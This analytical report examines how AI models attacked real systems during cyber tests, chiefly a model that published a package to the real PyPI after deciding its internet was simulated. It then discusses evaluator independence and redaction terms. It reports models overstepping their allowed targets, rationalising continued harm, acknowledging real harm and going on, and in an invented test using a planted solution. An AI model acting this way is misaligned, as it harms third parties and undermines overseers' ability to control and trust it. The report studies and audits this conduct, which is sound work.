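The transcript contains about 1,880 actions. The model reached the internet at around action 30, settled on its plan by action 69 and published the package after about action 1,400. At action 81 it remarked that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay, then concluded with fair confidence that the internet was simulated.

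Its reasons were poor. According to Anthropic, the model did not recognise the organisations that vouched for the websites' security certificates, although they were genuine. It also took the date on the systems, 2026, as proof that they were staged, but the date was correct.

Anthropic classified what the model wrote about each new piece of evidence. The model described the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% of cases, ignored the question of whether it was real in 27%, and clearly called it real in 1%. The 1% is three cases, so the percentages must describe roughly 270 actions, not the whole run.

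Using the model's written reasoning as evidence of its beliefs assumes that the model knew why it acted and wrote it down honestly. If it did, the counts favour the view that it sincerely believed it was in a simulation. But the model also noted five times that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. Those remarks sound as if it didn't care which was true, though all five concerned practical steps and none came while it was considering something harmful.

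### Showing the evidence to fresh copies

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, Anthropic showed the outputs from the run to separate copies of the model, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system.

The gap between 79% and 1% is large, but the two figures come from different tasks. The copies had to answer a direct question, while the original model could ignore the question. The copies also hadn't read pages of text about a simulated exercise. Anthropic doesn't report how often the copies would call an output real when it came from a good simulation. If they did so 60% of the time, an answer of "real" would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3.

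However, the prompt's assurance that there was no internet can't excuse the model's belief once enough contrary evidence has accumulated. Suppose the assurance made the model 99% sure, and each output was three times as likely to come from a real network as from a simulated one. Five independent outputs would raise the probability of a real network from 1% to 71%. The model instead supposed that the simulation was very elaborate, which would explain all the outputs at once. But the testers would have had to build imitation email providers, payment services and security scanners for one exercise. The model never systematically tested the idea.

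Testing whether the internet was real might not have helped. In another of the incidents, an internal research model of similar ability spent about 50,000 tokens on this question and wrongly concluded that its internet was a sealed replica. It counted 31% of the evidence as real, while a fresh copy of the model counted 66%. When Anthropic replayed that stretch, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

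### Asking questions in the middle of the run

A researcher can cut a finished transcript at any point, insert a question from a human and sample the model's answers. Anthropic did this throughout the Mythos 5 run, asking whether the model's actions might affect real systems.

Soon after the model committed to its plan, about 88% of answers acknowledged a possible real effect. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package. It should have risen, because the evidence for a real internet had been growing all that time. The share then jumped to about 40% after a compaction, in which software replaces a long history with a summary. Nothing outside the model had changed at that moment, so the belief depended heavily on how the history was written down and was not very stable.

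When the question was presented as a private note that the operators would not see, admissions of possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. This is the best behavioural evidence for concealment, but it is modest. Nearly three quarters of the "private" answers still did not admit possible harm, and a promise of privacy may itself suggest that there is something to admit. Asking private questions about harmless matters would show how much of the increase comes from the wording.

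When the model did admit some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was carrying on. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the admission and said that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, and when challenged it called this a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2%. The two answers can't both be honest reports of the same belief. Even if the 5% was sincere, that much chance of attacking strangers' computers was a good reason to stop.

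Pointed questions can also lead a model to an answer. Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company in a third incident, said 75% of the time that it had authorisation. When asked who exactly had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not. The more pointed wording may have made the model think harder, or it may only have suggested the expected answer.

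### Replaying the run with edited evidence

Resampling lets researchers study the model's actions without asking it anything. They edit the transcript just before a decision, let the model continue from there many times, and compare its actions with those it takes after the unedited version. Anthropic did this at action 58, when Mythos 5 was only exploring, and at action 67, when it was about to commit to the upload. Some edited outputs contained extra signs that the system was real, such as genuine-looking certificate details, and others contained signs that it was fake.

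At action 67, the model said the target might be real in about 11% of replays, and signs of a real system raised that share to 88%. The share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. In one replay, the model wrote that this looked like the real index or a very complete simulation, and added "proceeding regardless".

The model's view of reality may still have affected its actions. The "might be real" category includes passing hedges, so the edits may have changed what the model mentioned much more than how likely it thought real harm was. When the researchers asked at the end of the replays whether real people or systems might be affected, 17% of the answers acknowledged that they might be after signs of a real system, compared with 10% after the unedited transcript, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. A model that sincerely raised its estimate of the chance of real harm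 from 1% to 5% could produce the same pattern. With 50 replays in each condition, a 15-point drop in harmful actions could also easily go unnoticed.

A blunter edit did change the model's behavior. When the researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of the replays, it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. This is hard to explain by complete indifference, since an indifferent model would have carried on as before. But network software doesn't normally produce a line like that, so the model may have taken it as an instruction or as a sign that someone was testing it.

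The researchers also inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When this message was the last thing the model read, it stopped at once in 90% of replays. When the model had taken one turn of its own after the message, it stopped in 55%, and after three turns, in 40%. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". The model could follow the rule but did so less often after a few steps of work, and this drop has little to do with whether it thought the world was real.

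For the internal research model, the researchers also wrote the opening of its reasoning themselves. They started each replay from the point where the model had originally recognised a real company and backed off. When the opening called the situation real, the model backed off within ten actions in every replay. When the opening called the internet simulated, it never backed off, and with no added opening it backed off in 5.5% of replays. So, at least for that model, a firm statement in the reasoning could change the actions. This makes it harder to dismiss Mythos 5's statements about simulation as having no effect on its actions.

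### Two tools for reading activations

As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic used two tools to search these activations for doubts that Mythos 5 had not written down.

The template lens, or T-lens, compares an activation with the average activation that comes before a chosen word in a large body of text. If the activation resembles the average for "perhaps", the model may be representing uncertainty even if it writes something else. In sentences that described the environment as simulated, without hedging, words expressing uncertainty were elevated at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The difference is small, and a single word gives little idea of what the model was uncertain about.

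A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a paragraph of plain English. For 44 (19%) of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, the NLA's paragraph contained some indication that the environment was real. But NLA paragraphs sometimes contain invented details, and the examples are ambiguous. One described a "real" payment page loading, which might mean only that the page worked. To interpret the 19%, a checker would need the same rate for runs where the environment was simulated.

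The researchers also applied NLAs to 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. In 103 of them (4%), the NLA explanations repeatedly described the model as rationalising, for example as building a justification for continuing. Anthropic says this may be innocent, because the model was writing an argument for continuing and the tool may simply have described that text.

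They ran a control on the internal research model. The same signal appeared in 10 of the 210 answers in which that model continued its task. It did not reliably appear in any of the answers in which the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. But those answers contained no argument for continuing, so the comparison can't rule out the innocent explanation. The second group may also have been small. If it was only the 15 other answers to the same question, a true rate of 5% would produce no signals nearly half the time.

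Anthropic calls this evidence weak and inconclusive. It says it trusts the model's stated reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, while replays and activation tools are more sensitive to setup. That is a fair reason for caution about new tools, but stated reasoning and follow-up answers depend on the model reporting its reasons honestly, which is the point in dispute. The replays deserve more weight on this question because they compare the model's actions under different conditions. Anthropic also has more confidence in such comparisons than in single rates, since a badly calibrated grader distorts comparisons less.

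### The same model in AISI's test

Mythos 5's attack on a public software project in AISI's July test helps distinguish between the explanations. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the model as reasoning that GitHub, which hosted the project, was probably "genuinely real", but the model still treated the project's developers as part of the test. It had stopped claiming that everything was simulated and kept only the part of that claim it needed to continue.

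Anthropic saw something similar when it rebuilt its own incidents in a simulator. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. In about three quarters of those harmful runs it treated everything as simulated, and in the rest it accepted that the infrastructure was real but called the people bots or actors. It never did severe harm after writing that both the infrastructure and the people were real. In these runs, though, the model was right that the environment was fake.

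Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) applied the replay method to the GitHub attack. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) gives the results. The model began the attack in 83% of replays, but in 13% when a warning about real people was inserted beforehand. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped in 2% of replays, and in only 5% when it saw explicit evidence that the developers were real.

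The clear notice may have worked so well in the PyPI replays because it came before the upload. Anthropic did not report testing a similar notice late in that run, when the model was already using stolen credentials. Judging by the GitHub evidence, a late notice might have had little effect.

AISI studied the attack separately. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that AISI found the model often acknowledged the harm and went ahead even after being told that its target was a real person unrelated to the test. A mistaken belief that it was in a simulation cannot explain those cases, unless the model acknowledged what it was told without believing it.

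### How the three explanations compare

| Result | Sincere but biased belief | Indifference | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh copies called far more of the evidence real | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| More admissions when the answer was "private" | Fits poorly | Says little | Fits |
| Signs of a real system changed statements but not actions | Fits if the doubt stayed small | Fits | Fits poorly, since the model wrote the doubt down |
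| A clear notice ended the original upload route | Fits | Fits poorly | Possible, if the notice made pretending useless |
| In the GitHub attack, the model went on after acknowledging real harm | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits poorly |

Concealment has the least support as a general explanation. A model hiding what it knew would have had no reason to write that PyPI looked real and that attacking it would be wrong, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence of its actions. The other two explanations are probably both partly right. The model seems to have favoured whatever conclusion let it continue, and to have given too little weight to the risk of being wrong, especially once it had started.

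Training may have encouraged this. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that concludes "this isn't real" during training is often correct. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model used that conclusion to justify reckless, dishonest or destructive acts. Anthropic did not find a single root cause.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "belief". Anthropic says its own researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold one. A practical standard is that a model believes something if it gives much the same answer however someone asks, and acts accordingly. By that standard, Mythos 5 had no settled belief about whether its surroundings were simulated or real. A checker could fairly have reported in July that the model usually described its environment as simulated and that nobody had yet tested whether this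 explained its actions. AISI was more careful at the time. In its August technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, AISI wrote that it was uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

### What outsiders have been able to check

Language models graded most of the outputs in Anthropic's experiments, and people could read only some. In the longer replays, another Claude model made up the responses of the outside systems, so the model under study could have been right to suspect a simulation. The replays also kept the earlier part of the run, including harmful steps the model had already taken, and this may have made it more likely to continue acting harmfully.

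Anthropic was also studying its own product. Its July account suited the company because it put most of the blame on a network setting. The September assessment is more believable partly because it doesn't suit the company. In it, Anthropic says it was a mistake to leave out some training meant to teach models to respect boundaries, and that this probably contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour. But Anthropic still chose the questions, the edits and the points at which to replay the run.

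It has published the PyPI transcript, so anyone can read it and dispute the classifications. Rerunning the replays requires access to Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to approved organisations, and reading the activations requires the model's weights.

Anthropic agreed to give METR access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents for an independent investigation. The initial term was eight weeks, which the two can extend. If the term began when Anthropic announced the agreement, it would have ended in early November. METR appears to have published no findings on these incidents by early December 2026.

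Two METR reports from that autumn could easily be mistaken for the result of the investigation of the hacking incidents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. METR's November report is about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that it is separate from that investigation.

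## Choosing who checks and what is published

Suppose someone searches the records of a test and reports finding no breach. The report could come from the developer, from a firm the developer pays, or from an evaluator with no stake in the result. Even if all three ran the same search, their reports would not be equally strong evidence, because a reader has to consider what each would have published if the search had found something. For a clean report, the likelihood ratio for a breach is

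share of breaches missed + share found × chance that the reporter leaves out a finding.

Suppose a search has 90% recall and the developer would leave out a finding 30% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a clean report is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30, or 0.37, so the report lowers a 50% suspicion to 27%. The suspicion would fall to 16% with a paid evaluator who leaves out findings 10% of the time, and to 11% with an independent evaluator who leaves them out 2% of the time. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. A developer can leave out a finding without lying, by narrowing the question or classifying a case as too mild to mention.

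Independence can't make up for a poor search. If the independent evaluator sees so few records that its recall is only 50%, its clean report leaves the suspicion at 34%, higher than after a clean report from the developer. It matters less who reports a breach, because a developer has little reason to invent one.

### Records that only the developer can supply

The share of problems an evaluator catches depends largely on records the developer controls: the training data, saved versions of the model, raw reasoning, internal logs and the full list of runs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks that for a thorough investigation of an incident, investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could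 also have models retrained without parts of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

Victims sometimes have their own records. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that OpenAI's agents took over two and a half days. Those records could show what the agents did in Hugging Face's systems, but only OpenAI could supply the agents' reasoning.

### METR's terms in the Hugging Face investigation

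On 29 July 2026, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the attack: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question, which is fair because the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. But the answer could also shift some blame from the model to the test.

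The agreement excluded several questions that METR had recently said such an investigation should answer: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure.

The investigators planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. They spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They could not query the main internal model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed to its own researchers too. METR could therefore describe that model's reasoning but could not replay its decisions with edited evidence, which Anthropic had done with Mythos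 5.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report to the company had more than 100 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published report, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how the internal model was trained and used.

METR states at the start of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR had included a similar statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Readers can learn from such a statement whether the evaluator thinks the redactions matter, but they can't check that judgement.

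METR took no payment apart from the free model use.

### Whether that was independent

Critics said METR's review was not independent. OpenAI had set the dates, supplied the transcripts and kept the right to cut the text, and it could choose not to invite METR next time. The risk of not being invited back seems more serious than the free use of OpenAI's models, which METR needed for the review and could not keep as income.

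METR admits much of this. Its work depends on good relations with companies, and it knew that its report might discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It says these concerns affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It also changed some of the emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. METR accepted the terms because it thinks that involving outside researchers early is very valuable and that the investigation set a good precedent. It stands by its main claims.

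The critics are right that an investigator who needs the company's goodwill is not fully independent. But METR published findings that OpenAI had reason to dislike, including false entries in the transcripts, and without its investigation readers that summer would probably have had only OpenAI's account. Readers can give considerable weight to METR's answers to the seven questions, but they can't infer from its silence that there were no problems in the areas the agreement excluded.

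### The arrangements of late 2026

When Anthropic announced its September agreement with METR on the break-ins during its own tests, it said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary.

In October, Anthropic gave a METR team "employee-like access", and the team will publish its risk assessments, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the terms on redaction. Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs the company's approval to publish.

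OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and announced four "embedded assessors", outside groups that work inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the projects. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's and Apollo's terms at length.

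| Evaluator | Scope | Access | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, on Anthropic's incidents | Four incidents; eight weeks, which the parties can extend | Transcripts from the period of the incidents and beyond it; staff may share confidential information | Anthropic's summary of the agreement gives no terms |
| METR, inside Anthropic | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Six people with company computers, office space and internal tools; no customer data, legally privileged material or, normally, details of model architecture | Anthropic has no veto; it can require redactions only in narrow, predefined categories, and METR can publicly dispute them |
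| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls; four months | Six people; selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further assessment of monitoring is planned | Samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Publishes its findings, subject to OpenAI's rules on confidential information and delays |
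| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance | Reports to the company and the public, under the same general rules |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs by studying the models' internals | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |

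OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that these terms break that promise and that Goodfire's role looks more like contract work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can often approve the individual members of the teams. It adds that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

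In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could deter someone from reporting a problem. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

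Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. How informative a refusal is depends on how often OpenAI also refuses to confirm harmless facts. Suppose a fact has a 10% chance of being damaging, and OpenAI would refuse to confirm 70% of damaging facts. If it also refuses to confirm half of the harmless ones, to protect secrets, a refusal raises the probability that the fact is damaging from 10% to only 13%. If it refuses to confirm only 5% of the harmless ones, the probability rises to 61%. Apollo should therefore publish how many confirmations it asked for and how many OpenAI refused.

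Anthropic's October terms are the strongest for an outside reader, mainly because they define in advance what the company can redact. They still leave a gap in checking the reasoning claim, because METR normally can't see a model's architecture, which partly determines how far the model can reason without writing anything down. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when there is a real need.

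Both companies also choose their own evaluators. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV, reports that both had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

### When the developer pays

Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. A month later, Anthropic listed financial independence among the things an evaluator needs.

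Accenture has many other clients, so it could probably afford to lose Anthropic. But it also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it benefits when they trust the models. A paid evaluator's report is more believable if the fee is fixed in advance, the developer can't end the contract over a finding, and the evaluator can publish without approval.

### The right to learn later that a test was faulty

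Contracts for AI testing usually cover a single engagement. For example, they require the tester to tell the customer if the work exposes the customer's data. The SC Media commentary points out that the customer may never hear about a fault the tester discovers months later while working for someone else. Irregular's open network connection affected tests for several companies.

The commentary proposes that contracts give customers two rights. The tester would have to notify every customer whose runs used a seriously faulty configuration or service, no matter whose test revealed the fault. Customers could also ask the tester to trace past runs and report which ones the fault affected. A useful notice would identify the runs and their dates, the control that failed, any outside network activity, the evidence the tester has examined, and any evidence it can't find.

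None of this works unless the tester kept a configuration record for every run. It should include:

- the version of the harness or environment
- the network rules actually in force
- the list of permitted targets
- the settings of the model and its safeguards
- whether other customers shared the infrastructure
- the dates
- an identifier for the stored evidence

Suppose the tester in the invented coding test later learns that one version of its harness gave the model access to the answers. If the records show that 60 of the 500 runs used that version, and the model solved the task in all 60, the developer can exclude those runs and report 340 out of 440, or 77%, until it reruns them. Without the records, all 400 solved tasks are in doubt.

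The customer is usually the developer, so these rights don't guarantee that the public hears about a fault. The developer should promise in its published statement to tell the public about any fault it learns of.

### A completed statement for the invented test

The one-page statement below covers the invented coding test. Because of the checks, the company has had to qualify two of its three claims and withdraw the third.

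> Model A solved 400 of 500 public coding tasks (80%; 95% interval 76% to 83%) on 2–6 November 2026. Company A built the model and paid Firm B to run the test. Nonprofit C reviewed the records without payment but used $20,000 of free model access. Company A chose both Firm B and Nonprofit C. The test ran the 28 October version of the model, with standard safeguards, on harness 7.3 under network policy 12. It permitted no outside targets and used no shared servers. The evidence is in file B-0417, and Firm B will keep all logs until the end of 2028.

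| Claim and verdict | Checks and results | Power or recall | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model had not trained on the tasks. False for three tasks; we found no others. | We searched all training text and practice environments for copies and reworded versions. Without the three tasks, all of which the model solved, the score is still 80%. On 400 sealed tasks of similar difficulty, it scored 78%. | The search found 41 of 50 planted rewordings (82%). The sealed comparison had an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point inflation. | Company A searched the data. Firm B ran the sealed tasks. |
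| The sandbox held. No breach found in 494 runs; unknown for six. | Attempts to connect out before each day's runs failed. The firewall logs and transcripts show no outside connection. Six runs have no network log. Counting the four that the model solved as failures gives 79%. | The search found 46 of 50 planted breaches (92%). | Firm B ran the checks. Nonprofit C planted the breaches. |
| The reasoning shows no cheating. Withdrawn as evidence. | In 60 extra runs, we left a marked solution within reach. The model used it in 48 runs and acknowledged this in 29. | The reasoning revealed 60% of known cases. | Nonprofit C |

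> Nobody outside Company A has seen the training data, so nobody outside has checked our search of it. We redacted two passages about training methods from Nonprofit C's report, and Nonprofit C says that neither redaction affects its conclusions. We have published 50 transcripts, which Nonprofit C chose at random. We will publish a corrected score within 14 days if anyone shows us that another task was in the training data, if new evidence shows that a run reached an outside network or the answers, or if Firm B learns of a fault in harness 7.3 or network policy 12, even through another customer's test. Firm B's contract requires it to tell us which runs the fault affected. Nonprofit C can publicly dispute any correction, or our failure to make one.
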